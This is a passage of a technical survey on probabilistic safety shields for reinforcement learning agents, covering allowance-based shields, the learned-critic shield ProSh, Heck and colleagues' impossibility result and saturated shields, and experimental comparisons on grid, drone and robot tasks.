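If β is slightly too high, the shield may exclude the best policy, because that policy gives some next state less allowance than β requires. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the loss of reward shrinks to zero as β approaches the true values, provided some policy has a total risk strictly below ε. In the proof, they mix a little of the safest action into the best policy, which frees enough allowance to cover the excess.

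In their 2026 paper on robust shields, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues put a number on this loss. If d is the largest amount by which β is too high and total rewards lie between −B and B, the loss is at most 2Bf, where

f = d / (d + ε − β(s₀)).

For d = 0.1 percentage points, ε = 5%, β(s₀) = 1% and B = 1, the loss is at most 0.05. If β(s₀) is 4.9% instead, the same error allows a loss of up to 1, which guarantees nothing for a task that gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Accurate bounds therefore matter most when the limit is barely achievable.

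### Six test tasks

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on six tasks. In these experiments, a neural network outputs the allowances and two ordinary actions. If the first action fits the allowance, the agent takes it. If only the second fits, the program mixes the two, giving the first as much probability as the allowance permits.

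| Task | States | Longest episode | Limit ε | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 40 | 0.001 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb 1 | 81 | 100 | 0.05 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb 2 | 900 | 250 | 0.05 | 100,000 |
| Bridge crossing 1 and 2 | 400 each | 600 | 0.01 | 200,000 each |
| Pacman | Over 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 500,000 |

In the colour-bomb grids, the agent looks for a coloured zone while avoiding bombs, and each move has a 10% chance of going in a random wrong direction. In bridge crossing, it must get past lava, and that chance is 4%. In Pacman, it collects coins while avoiding one ghost, and the safety model leaves out the coins. The media-streaming task differs from the one in the RECREG experiments in that an empty buffer reduces the reward and the violation is using the fast setting more than 20 times. The agent fully controls how often it uses that setting, so this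 task hardly tests the division of risk.

The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training in every task. The theorem guarantees this because the model was exact, so the rewards are more informative. In all four grid tasks, the shielded agent reached or nearly reached the maximum reward of 1. It learned slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO in most tasks and much more slowly in bridge crossing. Without a safety requirement, the best route in that task is straight ahead, which PPO finds immediately, while the shielded agent had to discover the bridge or the way around the lava.

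Even within its 1% limit, the Pacman agent could still have had an average of five violations per 500 training episodes.

The other two comparison methods learn about safety from experience. PPO-Lagrangian adjusts a penalty for violations during training, and CPO restricts each policy update to keep predicted violations within the limit. Both appeared to learn the constraint, but neither optimised the reward in any of the tasks. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suspect that these methods converge slowly when the limit is very strict.

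The comparison is uneven because the shield had the exact safety model, while the other methods had to infer danger from violations. In media streaming, a limit of 0.001 permits fewer than one violation in the 625 full-length episodes of training, which is far too little data to learn whether a policy meets the limit. The appendix lists a limit of 0.01 for PPO-Lagrangian and CPO in this task, ten times the shield's. If that isn't a misprint, both methods failed to earn a good reward even with the looser limit.

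In additional runs with a limit of 0.5, in media streaming and the smaller colour-bomb grid, CPO kept roughly within the limit and found the best policy, but much later than the shielded agent did. PPO-Lagrangian still failed in both. In the larger colour-bomb grid and both bridge tasks, neither method converged within a million steps.

### ProSh: a learned critic in place of the model

Most robots come without an exact safety model. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, replace it with a learned critic, a network that estimates the lowest expected future cost after each action. The allowance is now an amount of expected cost. At each step, their shield, ProSh, works as follows:

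- The agent proposes two actions, a probability for each, and an allowance for each.
- The shield raises any allowance that is below the critic's estimate for that action.
- If the average allowance fits the current one, the proposal stands.
- Otherwise the shield mixes in the backup action, the one with the lowest estimated cost, with just enough probability to make it fit.
- If the current allowance doesn't even cover the backup action, the agent takes that action for certain.

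Ignoring discounting, if the proposal needs 14, the backup action needs 6 and the allowance is 10, the agent takes the backup action half the time.

ProSh lets the agent divide its allowance among actions but not among the outcomes of an action. Every possible next state gets its own estimated minimum plus an extra amount that is the same for all of them, as in the last row of the table for states A and B. B could therefore receive 12.2% but never 21%. This is why the proof that ProSh preserves the best policy covers only deterministic environments, where each action has one outcome, so there is nothing to divide. For other environments, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest learning which outcomes should get more of the allowance.

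The cost guarantee also covers random environments, but it depends on the critic's accuracy. If x₀ is the initial allowance, γ the discount factor for costs and Δ the critic's largest error over all states and actions, the expected cost is at most about

x₀ + 2Δ/(1 − γ).

With the published discount factor of 0.995, the second term is 400Δ, so an error of 0.025 adds 10, which doubles a limit of 10. Each step costs 0 or 1, so the discounted total can be as high as 200. Keeping the added amount to 10 would therefore require the critic to be accurate to about 0.01% of that range everywhere. The convergence results that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues cite apply to tables and certain idealised networks, and they don't give a value for Δ at any point in training.

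The guarantee for exploration is even weaker in practice. It covers a policy that takes an arbitrary action with a small probability ξ, and setting ξ = 0.1% adds 33 to the bound. In the experiments, ProSh adds random noise to every action.

A limit on expected cost also differs from a limit on violation probability. An average cost of 10 could mean ten violations in every run, or 200 in one run out of 20. Ending each run at its first violation, with a cost of 1, would bring expected cost closer to violation probability, but discounting would still give late violations less weight. An engineer can't simply remove the discount, because the error term grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

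The experiments used six simulated robot tasks from Safety Gymnasium, with three runs each:

| Task | Cost limit | Cost with ProSh | Reward with ProSh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 10 | Below the limit throughout | Above CPO, FOCOPS and PPO-Saute |
| Hopper | 10 | Below the limit throughout | Below PPO-Saute, similar to CPO and FOCOPS |
| Point Circle | 10 | Below after the first steps | Above PPO-Saute, similar to CPO and FOCOPS |
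| Car Circle | 10 | Below after the first steps | Above PPO-Saute, slightly below CPO and FOCOPS |
| Point Goal | 5 | Below on average, not in every run | Below CPO and FOCOPS |
| Car Goal | 5 | Below on average, within one standard deviation of the limit | Slightly below CPO and FOCOPS |

FOCOPS, like CPO, builds the cost limit into its policy updates. PPO-Saute, like ProSh, adds a remaining budget to the state, but it subtracts costs as they occur. It was the only method besides ProSh that was safe in nearly every task, but it earned almost no reward in the two goal tasks. ProSh seems to offer a good compromise in practice. Its low costs are an experimental result, though, and the theorem probably does little to explain them, given the size of the error term.

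### What an unresolved state has to supply

To use the division rule with unresolved states, an engineer needs a sound upper bound on the minimal risk from each one. An interval abstraction can supply these bounds, but an average over each state's members can't.

The safety game's verdicts alone give crude bounds of β = 0 for winning states and β = 1 for all others. These pass the test because each winning state has an action that always leads to another winning state. If a move carries a 2% chance that wind will blow a drone into an unresolved state, the game's shield blocks it, whereas the division rule uses two percentage points of the allowance for it. With a limit of 5%, the agent could even enter an unresolved state deliberately in one run out of 20, after which it would have an allowance of 1 and the shield would permit every action.

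Bounds from different sources may each be sound but fail the test when used together. Suppose a special analysis shows that a landing procedure has a 3% risk from some state, but the looser bounds for the next states average 8% under every action. An agent that arrives in that state with a 3% allowance has no permitted action. The engineer can raise the state's bound to 8%, or let the landing procedure take over for the rest of the run, which keeps the total risk within the limit.

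The shield also needs the probability that each action leads to each abstract state. If only ranges for these probabilities are available, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' robust version requires the division of the allowance to fit under the worst probabilities in the ranges. Their safety theorem assumes that all members of an abstract state have the same set of possible transition probabilities. Members of an unresolved state often differ, but the expected-value argument still works if the ranges cover all of them. The optimality theorem is harder to extend because it assumes that the concrete state can be determined from the sequence of abstract states and actions.

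### Bounds that are too high and estimates that are too low

The two kinds of error have very different effects. Consider an unresolved state whose true minimal risk is 10% for every member. The agent has an allowance of 5% and can choose between entering this state and a risk-free alternative. The table shows how often the shield lets it enter, and the total risk if it plays as safely as possible inside:

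| Value used for the state | Largest probability of entering | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 20% | 2% |
| 10% (exact) | 50% | 5% |
| 2% (too low) | 100% | 10% |

With a bound of 25%, each visit to the state uses two and a half times as much of the agent's allowance as it should, although entering is no more dangerous than before. If the bounds further on are tighter, the agent may be able to use the excess for other risks inside the state, but not in runs where it stays outside.

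When transition ranges are wide, an agent can lose allowance without taking any corresponding risk. In the example of the vehicle near an obstacle, braking led to a crash with a probability of 0.02 to 0.06 and back to Near with a probability of 0.10 to 0.30. An agent in Near with an allowance of 10% can brake and assign 13.3% to Near and nothing to Clear, since 0.06 + 0.30 × 0.133 = 0.10. If the true probabilities are 0.02 and 0.10, the average allowance after braking is only 3.3%, so the agent has lost the other 6.7 points.

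With the estimate of 2%, the shield's guarantee fails. The shield lets the agent enter every time, and no policy can bring the risk below 10% once the agent is inside. The group of 1,000 with ten doomed members is worse, because its 1% estimate lets an agent with an allowance of 5% enter in every run, even through a doomed member. Overestimates elsewhere don't compensate, because the agent chooses where to go, and an underestimated state appears to offer rewards at little risk.

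Estimates based on few samples tend to understate minimal risk, because it is a minimum over actions. If an action has a 2% chance of causing a violation, 50 samples show no violations 36% of the time. With five such actions, at least one looks risk-free about 90% of the time, and the recursion then picks one that does.

This probably partly explains why Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shields based on point estimates often missed the required safety level with small and moderate samples, while the robust version met it. But in a slippery version of Pacman, the ranges from small samples were so wide that no robust shield could start. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues measured safety on 15 episodes for each of three runs, which is enough to show that a limit was badly exceeded but far too few to confirm that a 1% limit was met.

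## A five-state example: why no shield is both safe and fully permissive at a positive threshold

The allowance shield needs the agent to divide its remaining allowance as well as choose an action, and most agents have no output for that division. An ordinary shield works with any agent because it needs only the history of the run and the agent's proposed choice. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck and colleagues prove that no ordinary shield can both keep every agent within a positive risk limit and leave every safe agent unrestricted.

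This case uses an exact MDP, with no abstraction or refinement loop. It shows the limits of what a risk threshold can guarantee over a whole run and includes measurements of how many actions different thresholds allow.

### Strong safety and strong permissiveness

The threshold ν is the largest acceptable violation probability over a whole run, however long it lasts. A policy is safe if its violation probability from the starting state is at most ν. The agent may propose a single action or a set of probabilities for several actions. The shield either accepts this proposal or restricts it to the safest actions, those that do not raise the minimal risk. The history the shield uses includes both the agent's past actions and the probabilities the agent used at earlier steps.

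Two properties would be desirable:

- **Strong safety:** with the shield in place, every policy has a violation probability of at most ν.
- **Strong permissiveness:** the shield never changes a choice made by a safe policy.

At ν = 0, the shield from the safety game is both safe and fully permissive, provided that some policy has no risk. A policy is then safe exactly when none of its choices can lead to a state with a positive minimal risk, so the shield can check each choice separately, regardless of what the policy does elsewhere. At ν = 1, a shield that accepts everything also has both properties, so the difficulty arises only for thresholds strictly between 0 and 1.

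### The fork

The proof needs only five states, which I will call Start, Left, Right, Crash and Home. From Start, a vehicle goes to Left or Right with equal probability. In either place, it can turn back, which takes it Home, or drive on, which leads to Crash. Take ν = 50%. There are four policies that don't choose at random:

| In Left | In Right | Violation probability | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
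| Turn back | Turn back | 0% | Yes |
| Drive on | Turn back | 50% | Yes |
| Turn back | Drive on | 50% | Yes |
| Drive on | Drive on | 100% | No |

A strongly permissive shield has to let the vehicle drive on in Left, because the policy that drives on only in Left is safe. It also has to let the vehicle drive on in Right, because the policy that drives on only in Right is safe. But then it accepts every choice of the policy that drives on in both states, and that policy always crashes. So a strongly permissive shield cannot have strong safety.

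In Left, the shield cannot distinguish the policy that always drives on from the one that would have turned back in Right, because both have the same history and make the same proposal. They differ only in Right, which this run will never visit. Better memory or more computing time would not help, because the run does not contain the information the shield needs. Changing the proposal only some of the time would not help either, since any change interferes with a safe policy.

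The same argument works for every ν strictly between 0 and 1. Let x be the smaller of ν/2 and (1 − ν)/2, and change the first step so that it leads to Left with probability x, to Right with probability x, straight to Crash with probability ν − x, and to Home otherwise. The risk is now ν − x for turning back in both places, ν for driving on in one of them, and ν + x for driving on in both. For a limit of 5%, the three risks are 2.5%, 5% and 7.5%.

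With exact bounds, the allowance shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoids this conflict because the division of the allowance contains information that an ordinary shield lacks. At Start, an agent with an allowance of 50% can give 100% to Left and nothing to Right, or the other way round. A policy that drives on at both Left and Right would need 100% at each, so the shield rejects its division before the vehicle reaches the fork.

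### Incurred risk and incurred safety

An ordinary shield has to assume how the agent would behave on the paths that the run did not take. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes the safest possible behaviour, and a pessimistic shield, which assumes the most dangerous.

As before, m(s) is the minimal risk from state s. Let M(s) be the largest violation probability that any policy can cause from s. If the agent makes choice d in s, write m(s, d) for the risk when it plays as safely as possible afterwards, and M(s, d) for the risk when it plays as dangerously as possible. For the choices made so far, including the one now proposed,

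incurred risk = Σ pₖ · (m(sₖ, dₖ) − m(sₖ)),

incurred safety = Σ pₖ · (M(sₖ) − M(sₖ, dₖ)),

where pₖ is the probability that a run with these choices follows the observed path as far as step k.

Incurred risk measures how much more dangerous the agent's choices on this path were than the safest ones. Incurred safety measures how much safer they were than the most dangerous ones. The shields use them as follows:

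- The optimistic shield accepts a choice if the incurred risk is at most ν − m(s₀).
- The pessimistic shield accepts a choice if the incurred safety is at least M(s₀) − ν.

Both shields always accept the safest actions.

A policy's violation probability is at least m(s₀) plus the risk incurred on any one of its paths, and at most M(s₀) minus the safety incurred on any one of its paths. The optimistic shield therefore blocks a choice only when the policy is certainly unsafe, which makes the shield strongly permissive. The pessimistic shield is strongly safe because it accepts a choice that adds risk only when the policy is certainly safe.

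Heck and colleagues' example has three hazards in a row, each with a 10% chance of a violation. The agent can avoid the first two but not the third. The minimum risk is therefore 10%, and the maximum is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. The limit is ν = 20%, and the agent proposes to take the first hazard with probability one half.

If it plays safely afterwards, its total risk is ½ × 0.19 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.145. The incurred risk is thus 0.145 − 0.1 = 0.045. This is below the optimistic shield's allowance of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the shield accepts.

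If the agent plays dangerously afterwards, its total risk is ½ × 27.1% + ½ × 19%, or 23.05%. The incurred safety is 0.271 − 0.2305 = 0.0405. The pessimistic shield requires at least 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071, so it blocks.

Both verdicts are reasonable, since the policy could have a risk of 14.5% or 23.05% depending on what it does at the second hazard. Suppose it always takes that hazard too. A run reaches the second hazard through the first one with probability 0.45, and taking the second then adds 0.45 × 0.09 to the incurred risk, for a total of 0.0855. A run that avoided the first hazard arrives with probability 0.5, and the total becomes 0.09. Both totals are below 0.1, so the optimistic shield never intervenes and the agent runs a risk of 23.05%.

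The pessimistic shield makes the agent avoid the first hazard, which raises the incurred safety to 0.271 − 0.19 = 0.081. This exceeds the required 0.071, so the agent can then take the second hazard, and its total risk is 19%.

### What the weak guarantees are worth

The optimistic shield is only weakly safe, which means that at every point in a run, some safe policy could have made the same choices so far. The pessimistic shield is only weakly permissive, which means it blocks a choice only if some unsafe policy could have made the same choices so far.

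Weak safety puts no useful limit on the total risk. Suppose the first step leads to one of 100 states with equal probability, and in each of them the agent can crash deliberately. With ν = 1%, a policy that crashes in only one of these states is safe. The optimistic shield allows a crash in whichever state the run enters, because crashing in that state alone incurs a risk of 1%. An agent that crashes in all 100 states has a total risk of 100%, and the shield never intervenes.

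A weakly permissive shield can also be very restrictive. At the fork, the pessimistic shield never lets the vehicle drive on, because it assumes that the vehicle would have crashed on the other road.

The δ-shield from the Pac-Man experiments lacks even these guarantees in some MDPs. With ν = 10% and δ = 0.5, suppose the safest first action has a risk of 10% and another has a risk of 14%. The δ-shield allows the second, because half of 14% is less than 10%, although no safe policy can start with it. When a risk-free action exists, the δ-shield blocks every risky one, so it can interfere even in an MDP where every policy is safe.

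### Saturated shields

Some shields between the two extremes have strong safety and are more permissive than the pessimistic one. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if accepting any additional policy would make it unsafe.

At the fork, one saturated shield lets the vehicle drive on only in Left, and another only in Right. Mixtures are also possible, such as a shield that lets the vehicle drive on with a probability of up to 30% in Left and up to 70% in Right, which limits the total risk to ½ × 30% + ½ × 70% = 50%. (The published formula for these mixtures has the harmless action in Right where it should have the dangerous one.) None of these shields is more permissive than another, because none accepts everything another accepts and more, so someone has to decide which safe policies to prioritize.

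A saturated shield exists for every MDP and every ν, but the general proof uses the axiom of choice and gives no way to compute one. For MDPs without loops, a linear program can find one. For the rest, Heck and colleagues build an approximation from a log of the agent's past choices:

- Start with a shield that accepts only the safest actions.
- Take the next choice from the log and add it to the accepted ones, together with the earlier choices in the same run that led to it.
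- Calculate the violation probability of the most dangerous policy that the enlarged shield would accept.
- Keep the addition if this probability is at most ν, and undo it otherwise.

Suppose the log of the fork lists driving on in Left first. Allowing this choice gives the most dangerous acceptable policy a risk of 50%, so the shield keeps it. Driving on in Right comes later in the log and would raise that risk to 100%, so the shield leaves it out. If the log had listed the choices in the opposite order, the shield would have kept driving on in Right instead.

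Each intermediate shield has strong safety, because the calculation covers all the policies the shield accepts. Outside the logged histories, the shield allows only the safest actions, so the calculation can use the minimal risk there. As the log grows, the shield approaches a saturated one. The order of additions still matters, since a useless early choice can use up risk that a valuable choice would need later. Heck and colleagues suggest filtering early additions with another shield.

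They also describe an online version that needs no log. It blocks a risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, repeats the construction after the episode ends, and can accept the choice from the next episode on. Another version, the memoryless shield, decides using only the current state and the proposed choice.

### What each threshold let through

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on four models. One is a small grid with slippery cells and a pit. Two simulate drone deliveries on grids of 13 × 8 and 21 × 15 cells, with obstacles and a zone where other drones fly. In the fourth, a power manager tries to serve as many requests as possible before a battery runs out. On each model, they used a greedy agent trained only for reward, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices, and a random agent. They tested each agent with three values of ν, giving 36 combinations of model, agent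 and ν.

The offline shield in the table comes from a log of one million steps. The table also includes an additive δ-shield for comparison, which limits how much a single choice may raise the risk. "Accepted" is the share of the agent's choices that the shield accepts over the first 50 steps. The "zero-risk" shield allows only the safest actions, which carry no risk in these models.

| Model and agent | Risk without shield | Accepted by zero-risk shield | ν | Offline: risk | Offline: accepted | Additive: risk | Additive: accepted |
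|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, greedy | 24.0% | 20.7% | 1% | 1.0% | 21.8% | 0.1% | 21.1% |
| Drone, greedy | 24.0% | 20.7% | 5% | 5.0% | 25.9% | 0.1% | 21.1% |
| Drone, greedy | 24.0% | 20.7% | 20% | 20.0% | 65.6% | 24.0% | 100% |
| Drone, timid | 1.4% | 55.4% | 1% | 1.0% | 83.0% | 0.2% | 72.8% |
| Drone, timid | 1.4% | 55.4% | 5% | 1.1% | 85.5% | 0.2% | 72.8% |
| Drone, timid | 1.4% | 55.4% | 20% | 1.1% | 85.5% | 1.4% | 100% |
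| Power, greedy | 47.9% | 77.1% | 1% | 1.0% | 79.2% | 47.9% | 100% |
| Power, greedy | 47.9% | 77.1% | 5% | 5.0% | 84.8% | 47.9% | 100% |
| Power, greedy | 47.9% | 77.1% | 20% | 9.7% | 90.8% | 47.9% | 100% |
| Large drone, greedy | 91.2% | 16.0% | 1% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 0.0% | 16.0% |
| Large drone, greedy | 91.2% | 16.0% | 5% | 5.0% | 25.6% | 0.0% | 16.0% |
| Large drone, greedy | 91.2% | 16.0% | 20% | 20.0% | 74.3% | 13.9% | 91.5% |

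In power management, the additive shield left the greedy agent's risk at 47.9% for every ν, including 1%. None of the agent's choices raised the minimal risk by more than the shield allows for one decision, but the increases added up. The additive shield let the risk exceed ν in 12 of the 36 combinations. The offline shield kept it within ν in all 36, as the theory guarantees.

A higher threshold helped much more in some cases than in others. For the greedy agent on the smaller drone grid, raising ν from 0 to 5% let through about five more of every 100 choices, and raising it from 5% to 20% let through another 40. That agent's own risk is 24%, so a threshold of 20% leaves it almost unrestricted. For the timid agent on the same grid, a threshold of 1% raised the share of accepted choices from 55.4% to 83.0%. The random agent on the large grid used its full 5% of risk, but its share of accepted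 choices rose only from 76.2% to 76.5%.

In the small grid with the pit, the zero-risk shield accepted 2.0% of the greedy agent's choices, or one in 50. Presumably the agent took one step and then proposed the same risky move 49 times. An agent that trained with the shield would adapt and try something else, so accepted shares like this one probably exaggerate how much a strict shield restricts such an agent.

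### Where the new shields did worse

The additive shield sometimes stayed within ν and accepted much more than the offline shield. For the greedy agent on the large grid at ν = 20%, it accepted 91.5% of choices with a risk of 13.9%, while the offline shield accepted 74.3% with a risk of 20.0%. Perhaps the offline shield used its risk on choices that came early in the log. Nobody could have relied on the additive shield's advantage without first calculating the agent's total risk.

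The offline shield has a different weakness with the timid drone agent. The agent's own risk is 1.4%, so none of its choices need blocking at ν = 5%. The shield still rejected 14.5% of them, and raising ν to 20% made no difference. The shield treats every history separately, and because the wind can push the drone around, the drone rarely has exactly the same history twice. As a result, the shield keeps blocking choices in situations that are new to it.

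Ignoring the history helps with this problem in some models. For the random agent in power management at ν = 5%, the memoryless shield accepted 98.9% of choices and the offline shield 84.1%. But for the greedy agent on the smaller drone grid at ν = 20%, the memoryless shield accepted only 23.9% and the offline shield 65.6%. A shield that ignores the history and accepts a choice in a state must accept it on every visit to that state, which can add far more risk than accepting it once.

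The optimistic and pessimistic shields were of little practical use. With ν = 1%, the risk under the optimistic shield was 16.1% for the greedy agent on the smaller drone grid and about 78% for the random agent on the large one. These figures come from simulated episodes of 50 steps, so the risk over longer runs could be higher. The pessimistic shield allowed almost nothing that the zero-risk shield would have blocked.

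The online version was close to the offline one at low thresholds, but not always at high ones. For the greedy agent on the smaller drone grid, the online version accepted 25.4% at ν = 5% and 53.8% at ν = 20%.

Computing time was manageable in these tests, with the online shield handling between 700 and 1,800 decisions per second, including the simulation. None of the shields added more than 500 MB of memory. Longer episodes slow down the online construction. On the smaller drone grid, the rate fell from 2,200 decisions per second with 10-step episodes to 300 with 200-step episodes. Heck and colleagues didn't test episodes as long as Safety Gym's, which run for 1,000 steps.

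### Updating a shield in mid-run

The online shield changes only between episodes. Heck and colleagues prove that updating it at every step can break the limit even when every version of the shield is safe. The drawback is that an agent must wait until the next episode to make a choice whose risk already fits within the limit.

The fork shows why. At Start, the shield allows only the safest actions. If the vehicle goes to Left and the agent proposes to drive on, the shield calculates a worst case of 50% and allows it at once. If the vehicle goes to Right instead, the shield makes the same calculation and allows driving on there. Each run therefore ends with a safe shield, but which shield depends on where the vehicle went, so an agent that always drives on crashes every time.

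A refinement loop that runs during operation can cause the same failure. Suppose the limit ν is 5%, and the first step leads to one of two unresolved states with equal probability. Each state offers a risk-free detour and a shortcut. The initial upper bound on the risk of each shortcut is 100%, so the shield blocks both. To save computing time, the loop refines only the state that the agent has entered, and it finds that the shortcut there has a risk of 10%. If the agent would have taken the detour in the other state, taking this shortcut adds 0.5 × 10% = 5% to the risk of the whole run, which is exactly the limit, so the shield allows it. The shield would also have allowed the equally risky shortcut in the other state if the agent had entered that one, so an agent that always takes the shortcut has a risk of 10%, twice the limit. The refined bounds are all correct, but the shield exceeds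 the limit because which bounds it uses depends on the agent's path.

The shield can apply an update during a run if the model was right and the update only removes choices. Every action the agent can still take is one that the shield in force at the start of the run would have accepted, because the safest actions always pass. An update that accepts more choices has to wait until the run ends. If a refinement step shows that a state is more dangerous than the shield assumed was possible, the original calculation was wrong and the old guarantee already no longer holds.

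A system that runs continuously, such as a traffic light controller, also cannot wait, and here the allowance method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues has an advantage. The agent divides its allowance before it knows which state it will enter, so it might give 10% to one unresolved state and nothing to the other. If refinement then lowers the bound on the shortcut to 10%, the agent can take the shortcut in the first state but not the second, and the total stays at 5%. The proof still holds if the bounds change during a run, provided no update increases the allowance. The agent always has a permitted choice as long as the new bounds pass the usual test and are no higher than the old ones.

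Keeping an outdated shield is unsafe if the system itself changes. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) reports tests in which an agent's mass and braking force changed but its shield stayed the same. Collisions occurred mainly when the mass was high and the braking force low. Correcting the shield's parameters eliminated the collisions, although the corrected shield intervened more often when the brakes were weak.

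Frequent updates can also make learning harder, because the agent has to adapt to a new set of allowed actions each time. Brorholt and colleagues update their adaptive shield only between episodes and tried several intervals. In the aircraft-avoidance task, the final policy was unsafe in 12.9% of episodes when the shield was updated every 250 episodes, and in 7.0% when it was updated every 2,000. In a task where the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well, the shorter interval was safer, with 0% of episodes unsafe compared with 8.2%. But the policy trained with frequent updates earned far less reward in that task, so it may have been safer only because it attempted less.

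### The exact model behind the guarantees

Heck and colleagues assume the whole MDP is known. Their shields need the minimal risk from every state and the probability of every transition, and the pessimistic shield also needs the maximal risk. They suggest that modeling only the safety-relevant part could be enough, but say the guarantees would then require careful treatment.

Using an estimate instead of an exact value can remove the protection altogether. In the example with three hazards, the maximal risk was 27.1%. Simulating an agent that acts at random would give an estimate of about 18.8%, because that agent avoids each optional hazard half the time. If 18.8% were the maximal risk, no policy could break the 20% limit, so the pessimistic shield would allow every choice. An agent could then take both optional hazards and have a risk of 27.1%.

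For unresolved states, the offline construction is probably the easiest of these shields to adapt, because it needs only upper bounds. An engineer could replace the minimal risk with the upper bound from an interval abstraction, switch to the policy that gives that bound when the shield blocks a choice, and assume the worst probabilities within the ranges when checking an addition. The limit would still hold, by the same reasoning as for interval MDPs. But as with the allowance shield, wide ranges would use up ν faster or prevent the construction from starting.
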